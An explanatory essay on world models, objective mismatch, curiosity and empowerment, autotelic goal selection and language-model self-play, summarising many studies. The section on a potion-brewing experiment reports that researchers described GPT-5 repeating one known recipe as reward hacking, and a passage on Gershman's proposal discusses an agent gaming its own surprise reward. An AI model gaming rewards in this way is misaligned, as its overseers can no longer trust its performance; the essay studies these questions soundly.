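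Suppose a robot plays a ball game on a screen of 100 × 100 black-and-white pixels, and the ball covers 4 of them. A model that predicts everything except the ball gets 99.96% of the pixels right, though the game depends on the ball. Leaving the ball out can also produce fewer errors than guessing its position, because a ball in the wrong place makes 8 pixels wrong instead of 4. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten separate places, the prediction with the lowest squared error shows a faint ball in all ten. Its error is 3.6, compared with 4 for no ball. A model with limited capacity would gain more by getting another 20 pixels (1%) of a flickering 2,000-pixel background right than by predicting the ball.

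Predicting what usually comes next is different from predicting the result of an action. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that an agent needs to predict the results of actions. A model trained on videos of careful drivers may learn that cars stop at red lights without learning what happens when one doesn't.

Planning usually requires predictions many steps ahead, and errors can build up along the way. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, a 50-step prediction is right only 61% of the time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists this build-up as one reason that training for one-step accuracy may not produce good behaviour.

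### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the general problem. Objective mismatch arises when a designer optimises one quantity in the hope of improving another that may not be correlated with it. Here s is the current situation, a is an action, s′ is the next situation and r is the reward:

training: choose the model that maximises Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

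control: choose the actions that maximise the predicted Σ r(s, a)

The first line doesn't include the reward, so training penalizes an error that ruins a plan no more than any other error of the same size.

Their clearest example uses a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They started with a model that let a planner earn a reward of 176. They then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the planner's reward while heavily penalizing any loss of accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the test data improved slightly.

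Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for an accurate model that led to low reward, so this result shows only that such models can exist. But they also found signs of a mismatch between accuracy and reward in ordinary training. With some kinds of model, reward peaked and then fell while the error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing. Among 1,000 models of the cart, accuracy over the full range of situations had no clear relationship with reward.

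Planning can make a model's rare errors matter much more. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick plans whose reward the model overestimates. As *Mismatched No More* (2021) points out, an agent may seek out the small fraction of situations where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, gives an extreme case. A cart can drive left to a small reward or right towards a large one, but a wall blocks the way to the large reward. Aguilar Martín gave language models a description of the cart that left out the wall, and records of 40 runs of random driving. The models had to write a program that predicted the cart's motion, which passed only if it reproduced every recorded step to within a billionth of a unit.

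A random run hits the wall about 1.1% of the time, so the chance that all 40 runs miss it is about 63%. In the main test, 20 of 40 independent sets of runs missed it. Every program written from those sets passed, and each time the planner drove the cart into the wall and kept it there. With a hand-written version of the same faulty program, the planner earned 0.02, while a planner with the true model earned 17.77. The language models' programs did about as badly as the hand-written one.

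The programs passed on the same runs that the language models had used to write them, which is a weak test. But 40 fresh runs would still have a 63% chance of missing the wall, so most of the faulty programs would pass again. In contrast, a model that included the wall but doubled the friction failed a much looser accuracy test every time, yet the planner that used it lost no reward.

Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to the model's errors near the best route. This helped when there was little data, but a designer rarely knows the best route beforehand. *Mismatched No More* instead trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, which also teaches the policy to avoid situations where the model's predictions look unrealistic. This objective requires a task, so for an agent without a task, the designer first has to decide what the model should predict.

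### Reconstructing the observation

One option is to have the model reproduce the whole observation:

loss = average of ‖predicted image − actual image‖²

Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, does this in part. It compresses each image into a compact internal state, then predicts the next state from the current one and the action. It learns its behaviour from imagined sequences of these states, without having to generate the images. Its training loss has three main parts:

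loss = error in rebuilding the image + error in predicting the reward + gap between the predicted state and the state inferred from the new image

Reconstructing images gives the model something to learn at every step, even without reward. It also preserves details that may matter for a later task, so it is a natural choice for an agent that has no task yet.

But the loss still depends on how many pixels an object covers, so the model may leave out the ball. The reward term can correct this if the ball affects the reward, but not if there is no reward. Reconstructing images also uses capacity on noise. When the four-room robot watches the screen of random images, its internal state has to store all 10 bits of the current image, even though they don't help predict what comes next.

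### Predicting a learned description

LeCun proposes training the model to predict features of the next observation instead of the observation itself. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each observation into a list of features. A predictor then uses the current features and the action to predict the next features. The loss is the error in this prediction, the same kind of error that Pathak's curiosity module uses as a reward.

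*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the design predicts learned features because the future should be easier to predict in them than in raw images, and because predictable features should also be meaningful. The encoder could leave out the random images on the robot's screen, since none of their details are predictable.

When a world model is trained to predict an encoder's features, training can reduce the error by changing the encoder as well as the predictor. If the encoder turns every observation into zeros, the predictor can always predict zeros, and the loss is zero even though the model has learned nothing. This failure is called collapse. Destrade and colleagues describe two common ways to prevent it. One adds a penalty when the features vary too little between observations or duplicate each other. The other takes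 the target features from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

These safeguards keep the features varied, but they don't ensure that they describe anything useful. Encoding a ball that bounces unpredictably would raise the loss, so the encoder might leave it out. Encoding a clock in the corner of the screen would keep the loss low because the clock changes constantly and predictably, even if it has nothing to do with the game.

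Destrade and colleagues tried shaping the features directly for planning. They trained the encoder so that the distance between the features of two situations reflected the number of steps from one to the other. In their best version, the distance from one situation to another could differ from the distance back. They then tested planners in a space divided by a wall with a door, and in unfamiliar mazes. The table shows how often the planner reached its goal.

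| How the encoder learned | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with a penalty for too little variety | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Prediction, with a slowly updated copy | 46% | 43% | 4% |
| Distances that reflect travel time | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The travel-time method didn't need a reward for a particular task, because its practice goals were situations already in the data. This makes it promising for an agent that hasn't chosen its goals. But the method was tested in simple simulations, and Destrade and colleagues warn that it is biased when the world is random and probably inaccurate for places far apart.

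Predicting features doesn't remove objective mismatch either. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) trained a published JEPA model of a block-pushing task for five more passes through its data, in three separate runs. Each model's features have their own scale, so Cheung and He used a separate decoder to convert the predictions into physical quantities such as the block's position.

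After one pass, the one-step error had fallen by 32% and the planner's success rate had risen from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes reduced the error by another 11%, but success rose only to 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved after the first pass or later, error and success were essentially uncorrelated (−0.010). The planner still had room to improve, because when the block started in a part of the workspace that the data rarely covered, success rose from 80% to 89% after the first pass and then stopped.

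Cheung and He tested only one small model design, and they say that a single evaluation can't reliably detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points. The 15 models also differed in error by only about 15%. So the study is good evidence against using one-step error to choose between models that are already fairly accurate. It doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, since the first pass improved both measures.

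### Predicting only what affects value

A designer could also decide what the model needs to predict by looking at the reward. Let v(s′) be the value of the next situation, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there on. The value of taking an action is then:

r + γ × average of v(s′)

A model is value equivalent if this formula gives the same result under the model as in the real world, for every policy and every value function v in some chosen set. The model can treat two situations as the same whenever doing so doesn't change the result. A related method, value-aware learning, weights each prediction error by its effect on the estimated value.

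Suppose the four-room robot gets a reward only when picture 5 appears on the button box. The full rule for the box takes 24 bits, but the model only has to store whether each button brings up picture 5, which takes about 4.3 bits. It doesn't have to predict the random screen.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, applies a similar idea. It learned to play Go, chess and shogi at AlphaZero's level while planning with a learned model instead of the rules. Its loss adds up three errors over several future steps:

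loss = Σ (error in predicted reward + error in predicted value + error in predicted choice of move)

MuZero's own search provides the targets for its move predictions. The loss doesn't require the model's internal state to resemble the board, so the state can leave out anything that doesn't help predict moves, rewards or the value of a position.

Value equivalence solves the ball problem if the ball affects the reward, but the designer has to supply that reward in advance. If the reward moves from picture 5 to picture 3, the robot can't work out which button to press from its 4.3 bits. If there is no reward, a model that predicts zero reward and zero value everywhere is value equivalent, much as a collapsed JEPA encoder has zero loss. Value equivalence therefore isn't enough on its own for an agent whose goals aren't fixed yet.

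The designer could include value functions for many possible goals. Yu and colleagues note that a model's accuracy is well defined only relative to a set of policies and value functions. Adding a value function to this set can make the requirements on the model stricter but never looser. With a wide enough range of goals, the model would have to capture almost everything the agent's actions can affect. The travel-time method is a compromise, because it considers only the goals of reaching situations found in the data.

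### Capable agents must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its world, whether or not anyone trained it to make predictions.

Each goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent sees the full state of the world and never chooses its actions at random. The world has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.

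Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. By giving the agent goals and watching what it does, we can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and to aim for either at most k openings or more than k. The agent has to start with a different action for each option, so its first action shows us its choice. When k is small, a good agent chooses "more than k", and when k is large, it chooses "at most k". The best agent switches when k is about 30, so we can infer that the lever works about 30% of the time.

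If δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the formula guarantees an estimate within 0.07 of the lever's true probability. If n is 10,001, the estimate is within 0.007. But if the true probability is only 0.001, the error at n = 101 could be almost 0.005, about five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without knowing much about unlikely outcomes.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal has to be achieved with the next action, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. It would choose the better of two levers whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal for such goals need not contain any useful information about the probabilities.

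The original theorem already allowed for chance in the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends it to agents that choose some actions at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but δ now has to be below one half, because otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the two options every time and its choices would reveal nothing.

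The result for hidden states depends on how we define the goals. Cifuentes defines them by what happens in the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know anything about the hidden states. For example, an agent whose observations never change could be perfect at every goal about those observations without learning anything.

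The theorem assumes an agent that is already capable, so it doesn't establish which training objective would produce one. It is compatible with reconstruction, joint embedding, or trial and error without an explicit model. An agent trained on a single reward, as MuZero is for each game, may never become general enough for the theorem to apply.

Richens and colleagues argue that their result removes a key motivation for training agents without explicit models, since learning a model is unavoidable. That conclusion seems too strong, because if a capable agent acquires a model anyway, a designer could reasonably let it do so without explicitly training one. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, as they acknowledge.

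### A model depends on where the agent has been

None of these losses can make up for data the agent never collected. Lambert and colleagues found that a model of the cart trained only on data from an agent learning to balance the pole was inaccurate in situations outside that data. An agent practising one task tends to revisit the situations that matter for that task, but a later task may depend on quite different ones.

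A designer can broaden the training data by changing how the agent moves. In a space with a wall, Destrade and colleagues had the agent pick a direction and roughly keep to it, because purely random steps would have kept it in a small area. Changing the mix of existing data may help less. Cheung and He raised the share of examples with a block in rarely covered positions from 27% to 44%, but found no clear improvement in planning there.

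The choice of exploration reward therefore partly determines what the model learns, even if the loss stays the same. In the four-room building, a robot rewarded for prediction error would collect data mostly about the random screen. A robot rewarded for learning progress would collect data about the buttons, and one rewarded for empowerment might collect data only about the hall.

Acting on a bad model can also provide the data to correct it. When the runs of random driving did include a collision, the stronger language models Aguilar Martín tested could usually work out where the wall was. In tests with a single hard limit, such as the wall, they wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. A cart that kept learning could therefore discover the wall by driving into it. But when obstacles covered a two-dimensional region, the language models never found the correct rule in 156 attempts.

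This kind of correction works mainly when the model is too optimistic. If the model wrongly predicts a reward behind the wall, the agent goes there and finds none. If the model wrongly predicts that a door is locked, the agent has no reason to try it, so the mistake can last indefinitely unless something else makes the agent explore.

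## How can a system choose its own goals?

An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates, selects and practises its own goals. Curiosity and empowerment rewards score whatever the agent happens to do, while a goal also gives it something specific to practise and a test of whether it has succeeded. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a door is locked could correct the mistake if it sometimes set itself the goal of getting through the door.

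### The autotelic loop

In a 2022 survey of autotelic agents, Cédric Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a pair. One half is a description that the policy can take as input, and the other is a function that scores whether the agent has achieved it. Given a way to represent goals, the agent repeats five steps:

1. **Generate a goal**, such as "make picture 5 appear on the button box".
2. **Pursue it** with a policy that takes the goal as an input.
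3. **Score the attempt** with the goal's own scoring function.
4. **Update the skill**, so that the policy does better at this goal next time.
5. **Update the goal choice**, using the record of successes and failures.

A system can still learn from a failed attempt. If the four-room robot aims for picture 5 and gets picture 2, it can relabel the attempt as a success at showing picture 2. After pressing all eight buttons, it would know how to bring up every picture the box can show, regardless of which ones it had been aiming for.

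### Choosing by learning progress

The last step matters because most goals are either already easy or impossible, so practice on them is wasted. A common solution is to prefer goals on which the agent's success rate is changing, which applies learning progress to skills instead of predictions.

Suppose an agent has four goals and compares its success rate over the last 20 attempts at each goal with its rate over the previous 20. It chooses a goal uniformly at random 20% of the time, and otherwise chooses each goal with probability proportional to the absolute change in its success rate.

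| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Absolute change | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| B | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 49.4% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 40.6% |

Each goal gets 5% from the uniform choices. B and D share the other 80% in the ratio 25 to 20. The agent mostly ignores A, which it has mastered, and C, which it can't do at all. It returns to D because a falling success rate suggests that it is forgetting something it could relearn.

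As with prediction errors, random variation can look like progress. If the agent's true success rate on a goal stays at 50%, the rates measured over two sets of 20 attempts will still differ by 12.5 percentage points on average, which is half the change on goal B.

Goal C raises the same problem as a plateau in prediction error, since the agent may need only one good idea to succeed. The uniform choices mean the agent still tries Goal C occasionally, but with thousands of goals it would rarely return to any particular one.

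An agent that chooses goals in this way is still limited by its designer, who supplies the goal space (the set of goals the agent can represent) and the scoring functions. If the robot can represent only pictures on the box, it can't decide to prop a door open. Once it can show every available picture, it makes no further progress on any of them, so it chooses at random. Letting the agent describe goals in ordinary language makes the goal space far larger, but the system still needs a way to judge whether the robot has "tidied the room".

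### The case against fixed objectives

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that even a well-chosen goal can mislead a search. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method selected the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. In a hard maze, where the correct route at first led away from the exit, this method kept selecting robots that drove into dead ends near it.

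Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and selected robots that finished somewhere new:

novelty = average distance from this finishing point to the nearest earlier ones

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the usual method. On an easier maze both methods succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. In a closed maze, hitting the nearest wall soon stops being new behaviour, so the search has to find robots that steer better. The search also stores many odd behaviours that may lead to something useful.

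A later system, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), creates the problems as well as the solutions. Its agents are two-legged walkers, each paired with an obstacle course. POET repeatedly makes altered copies of the courses, with wider gaps or taller stumps. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to courses unlike those it already has. It also tests whether a walker from one course outperforms another course's walker on that course.

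One walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling along on one knee. Its descendant had to learn to stand up on a course with stumps, and when POET transferred it back to flat ground, it walked much faster than the original. Walkers trained from scratch directly on POET's hardest courses failed to solve them.

POET's open-endedness is limited because, as *TerraLingua* points out, every walker optimises the same fixed objective of completing its course. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) adds that POET needs a lot of computation and has no clear way to apply what its walkers have learned to unseen tasks.

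A more general weakness of novelty is that it is easy to achieve in a large space. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could keep finishing in new places by wandering off, and novelty search rarely found the exit. Similarly, a robot that places 12 identical cubes on a floor of 100 squares can make about a million billion arrangements. It could produce a new one every second for 30 million years without learning to do anything except put down cubes.

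### Whose idea of interesting?

A person would see after a few minutes that the cube arrangements were all much the same. OMNI, proposed by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune, is designed to get this judgement from a language model. It first uses learning progress to identify tasks that the agent can currently learn. The language model then selects the ones that seem worthwhile and different from what the agent already does well. It would probably select the panel for the lights and doors over the box of a million buttons.

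Pantè and colleagues use a model that takes video as input to choose training tasks for agents in the combat game StarCraft. After each round of training, the model receives recordings of the agents playing, their win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next task. In one example, a team gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, so a measure based on wins would have treated the task like goal C. The video model recommended more practice on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

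Beyond that one example, the method produced better training sequences than both a version without the video and methods based on numerical scores. This is good evidence that a success rate leaves out information about what an agent is ready to learn. However, the video model chose goals from a fixed list of StarCraft tasks rather than inventing them.

It is also unclear whose taste a language model's judgement reflects. Researchers usually assume that a model trained on human writing has absorbed what people find interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, point out that researchers had adopted this assumption without directly comparing the goals that people and models select over time. Even a model that copied human taste perfectly would reflect the taste of particular people, and it might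 reject goals whose value nobody yet sees. Novelty search succeeded in the maze partly because it kept behaviour that looked pointless at the time.

### Can an agent derive its own objective?

In OMNI, the standard for a good goal comes from outside the agent. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes deriving it from the agent's own state, so two agents with the same abilities could have different objectives because they expect different things.

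His formalism has two levels. At the lower level, the agent pursues a goal g, a situation to reach, and gets a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. V is the discounted return the agent would get by pursuing g, and V̂ is its estimate of V. At the upper level, each action is a choice of goal, and the agent's situation consists of its current goal and its internal state. A subjective function is the value function of this upper level, so it measures how good a choice of goal is for this particular agent.

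Gershman wants a subjective function to meet five criteria:

- It leads the agent to cover many goals instead of cycling among a few.
- It favours goals that the agent can achieve now, and moves on soon after the agent achieves them.
- It reuses calculations that the agent already makes at the lower level.
- It is hard to cheat, for example by deciding that every situation is rewarding.
- It doesn't depend on fine details of how the designer describes a situation.

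Maximising V would fail the first criterion, because the agent would keep choosing the nearest easy goal. Gershman's candidate is expected prediction error. At each step, the agent compares what it gets with what it expected:

prediction error = reward + γ × V̂(next situation) − V̂(current situation)

The subjective function is the average discounted sum of these errors. If V̂ stays fixed while we add them up, the intermediate estimates cancel, as they do in a shaping bonus, and leave:

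expected prediction error = V − V̂

For a single goal, the starting estimate is a constant, so maximising this quantity leads to the same behaviour as maximising the ordinary reward. When the agent compares goals, however, it favours those that will turn out better than it expects, and it stops favouring a goal once it can predict its own success.

If we treat the earlier success rates in the table as the agent's estimates and the recent ones as the true values, goals A to D have expected prediction errors of 0, 0.25, 0 and −0.20. An agent guided by absolute learning progress would choose D about two times in five, whereas one guided by expected prediction error would avoid it. Gershman prefers expected prediction error because an agent attracted to both positive and negative errors may spend a lot of time in unpleasant situations. But avoiding a skill that is getting worse seems wrong, at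 least until the agent has lowered its estimate enough for an improvement to surprise it.

Goal C exposes a bigger gap. An agent that always fails at a goal, and knows it, has V = V̂ = 0, so its expected prediction error is zero even if an hour's practice would give it the skill. To select such a goal, it would have to predict how well it will do after practising. Gershman accepts that the agent must anticipate which goals will bring positive prediction errors, but he doesn't say how. Estimating learning progress poses much the same problem.

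He also considers a version that adds some weight for V itself, so that an agent with accurate estimates still prefers better outcomes. He argues that the proposal is hard to cheat, because an agent that learned slowly to stay surprised would also earn less. This argument holds if the same learning improves both the policy and the estimates. Otherwise, an agent with a good policy and an estimate stuck at zero could keep earning reward for the same easy success forever. He asserts that his proposal also meets the last criterion, independence from how the designer describes a situation, but he gives no separate argument for this.

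Gershman reports no simulation of such an agent, and he calls the framework "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". His evidence comes from psychology. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump for them. Children asked to fetch a pencil mostly took an easy one, while those invited to play a game to get the pencil tended to jump. Gershman suggests that jumping teaches children more about their own abilities because the result is less predictable.

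That explanation is plausible, but learning progress or the fun of jumping would also explain the behaviour. His account of information-seeking is also rather flexible. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid the genetic test, which fits the account if they are too optimistic and expect bad news from the test. Pigeons will accept half as much food in exchange for a light that tells them whether food is coming, which fits if they are too pessimistic. To test the theory, an experimenter would have to measure optimism or pessimism before seeing the choice.

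### Which goals do language models choose?

Molinaro and colleagues tested goal selection directly, with a game in which players brew potions. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions, then picks two or four ingredients in order and learns whether the recipe was right. Some of the longer recipes build on shorter ones. After 144 turns, players are tested on all six potions. The 175 human players didn't know the test was coming and earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so most of their effort to learn was voluntary.

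Five language models each played a text version 50 times. One of them, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. In the last row of the table, a score of 0 means always choosing the same potion, and 1.79 means choosing all six equally often.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
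| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of potions chosen | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. Its test score was close to 17%, which is what a player who knew one recipe in six would score. Claude kept returning to the first potion on the list without finding its recipe. People worked through the potions and then often rehearsed them in rotation. Gemini did the same and learned more than people did, but its runs varied less than people's did.

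Asking the models to reason step by step changed the overall pattern little. GPT-5's success during free choice rose to 99%, but its test score reached only 32%. Telling models to act like the university students in the original study didn't help much either. Molinaro and colleagues report that their conclusions still held when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the on-screen version the students had used.

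They describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking, which seems a little harsh. The game confirmed each correct potion and nobody had mentioned a test, so repeating a known recipe was a reasonable way to succeed. Still, the result shows that a model can be very good at reaching goals without tending to choose goals that would teach it anything. Gemini's performance suggests that this isn't a fixed limit of language models.

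The experiment is only indirect evidence about OMNI, because a model that plays the same potion 140 times might still recognise, if asked, that a different one would be more interesting. But the results make it risky to assume without checking that a model's preferences match people's.

### Leaving agents without a task

Two other projects did not give agents a list of goals to choose from. In *TerraLingua*, agents live on a grid for at most 100 steps. They have to find food and can leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read and edit. The researchers varied how much encouragement the agents' instructions contained and ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

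| Instructions | Average survival of the population | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical rules only | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 steps | 9.6 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected food and reproduction, and soon died out. Populations given only the physical rules lasted almost as long as those given minimal guidance, but wrote less than half as much per agent. So the agents pursued things without a stated purpose, although hunger and their assigned personalities still gave them some direction. A sentence or two of instruction strongly affected what they did.

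Agents produced new artifacts easily, but most were repetitive. When agents had minimal guidance, a separate language model rated only about one in 250 of their artifacts medium or high for novelty. Yet these agents also built the longest chains of artifacts, each extending an earlier one. *TerraLingua* treats such chains as better evidence of open-endedness than novelty alone. That seems right, though later artifacts in a chain, such as repeated edits to a food map, aren't necessarily better than earlier ones.

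In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) also removed hunger. They let 13 copies of a coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7, control a body on a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Each session started with the word "Begin", and a program told the assistant to continue whenever it stopped. The island and the assistant's context reset every hour for 30 hours, but the assistant kept its own notes.

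The agents climbed hills, spelled their names with cubes, bowled the rock at pins and invented rules, such as circling a monument without touching the ground. One cancelled its juggling record after noticing that the cube had never really left its hands. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour meets standard behavioural criteria for play, but leave open whether the agents experienced anything.

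The behaviour was partly prompted, because the main agents had a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. Only five extra agents ran without it. The main runs therefore show what a capable model does when someone tells it to be curious without specifying a topic.

To test whether the agents had become more competent, Cloos and colleagues gave each of them four one-hour tasks and compared their results with those of 13 new agents that had empty notes.

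| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto that peak from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The model's internal numbers never changed, so the difference had to come from the notes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but a hard throw of the rock creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, one agent took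 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the peak.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and its towers improved when the researchers deleted that claim.

This is the clearest evidence so far that activity without an assigned task can produce reusable skills in a language-model agent. But the study compared these agents with ones that had no experience of the island, so thirty hours of assigned exercises, or of random goals, might have taught as much or more. Novelty was also easy to produce on the island. One agent made a different figure out of cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, but never learned to climb onto a platform, either in its 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. Another made a long series of discoveries and then spent most of its second 15 hours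 laying out patterns and constellations.

### Is sampling the same as curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents don't explore curiously at all. In their view, these agents draw varied outputs from a fixed model, and generating a thousand candidates and keeping the best one is still only sampling. For an agent to count as curious, they require four things:

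- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions for what they are likely to teach it.
- It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context.

An open-ended curious agent must also decide for itself what to investigate.

Choosing informative tests can save far more work than remembering past ones. Suppose one of 1,024 components in a chain is faulty. A system that inspects components at random and remembers nothing needs 1,024 inspections on average. If it remembers which ones it has inspected, it needs about 512. An agent that chooses the most informative test each time would check whether a signal reaches the middle of the chain, then the middle of the faulty half, and so on. It would find the fault in 10 tests, about 50 times fewer than with memory alone.

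The argument applies well to systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic score determines which versions are kept. Those programs influence what the models write next, so the system doesn't keep sampling from one fixed distribution. But it keeps programs because they score well, not because testing them would be informative, and people supply the scoring method. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that such systems have made impressive discoveries.

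Their blanket claim about current agents is harder to accept. They concede that a model's predictions can improve as observations build up in its context, but say that this alone doesn't guide its actions or outlast the context. The island agents' notes did outlast the context. The proposed test for lasting improvement is to reset an agent's context with and without its stored memory, and the experiments with edited notes come close to that. One agent suspected that a thrown block inherits the thrower's speed, predicted that a throw made while falling would therefore be weaker, and tested this successfully. It looks very much as if the agent chose that throw in order to learn from it.

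It is less clear whether the agents generally prefer informative actions, and 25 cube figures suggest that some don't. By Amayuelas and colleagues' own standard, when a system's workings are hidden, we can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated its curiosity, not that it has none.

Their definition also doesn't establish that curious agents discover more. Novelty search doesn't meet the definition because it has no model of its environment, yet it solved the maze far more often than the method that aimed for the exit. They cite three systems that choose actions based on expected learning. One of these, WorldLLM, writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and revises them as it acts. It did better with plain prediction error as its reward than with learning progress, which was harder to estimate. Another, AutoDiscovery, picks its own research questions based on how much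 the answers change a language model's beliefs, but only about datasets people give it.

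## Can a language model improve on tasks it sets itself?

The agents on the island improved through their notes, while the model's weights stayed the same. In proposer–solver self-play, a developer instead trains the model on problems the model wrote. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a problem, and another, the solver, attempts it several times. A check scores the attempts, and training updates both copies. Ideally, the problems get harder as the solver improves.

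### One round of self-play

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have a single model play both roles, with different instructions for each. A round has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, made up of a short Python program and an input.
2. **Check the problem.** Python runs the program twice. The system admits the problem only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output both times.
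3. **Solve.** The model attempts the problem several times.
4. **Score.** Python checks each answer. A correct one earns the solver 1, and the share of correct answers determines the proposer's reward.
5. **Update.** Training makes the better-scoring problems and answers more likely.

One program can supply three kinds of problem. If it doubles a number and adds 1, the solver might have to predict the output for 4, find an input that gives 11, or write the program after seeing that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 5. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

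### Which problems earn the proposer a reward?

If p is the solver's success rate, the proposer in *Absolute Zero* receives:

reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two separate copies of a model in turn, on questions written in ordinary language. No program works out the right answer. The solver answers each question several times, and the loop treats its most common answer as correct. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it, is:

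reward = 1 − 2|s − ½|

The proposer also loses some reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. Leaving that penalty aside, the two loops reward problems as follows:

| Solver's success rate | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1, depending on how far the wrong answers agree |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* gives the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right only occasionally. *R-Zero* gives the highest reward when half the solver's answers agree, so a question that the solver never gets right can earn the full reward if five out of ten answers contain the same mistake.

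With few attempts per problem, the *Absolute Zero* reward favours somewhat easier problems than the formula suggests, because the solver may fail every time, in which case the proposer gets no reward. With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the solver's success rate. This peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. A problem with a 1% success rate gives an average reward of only 0.07.

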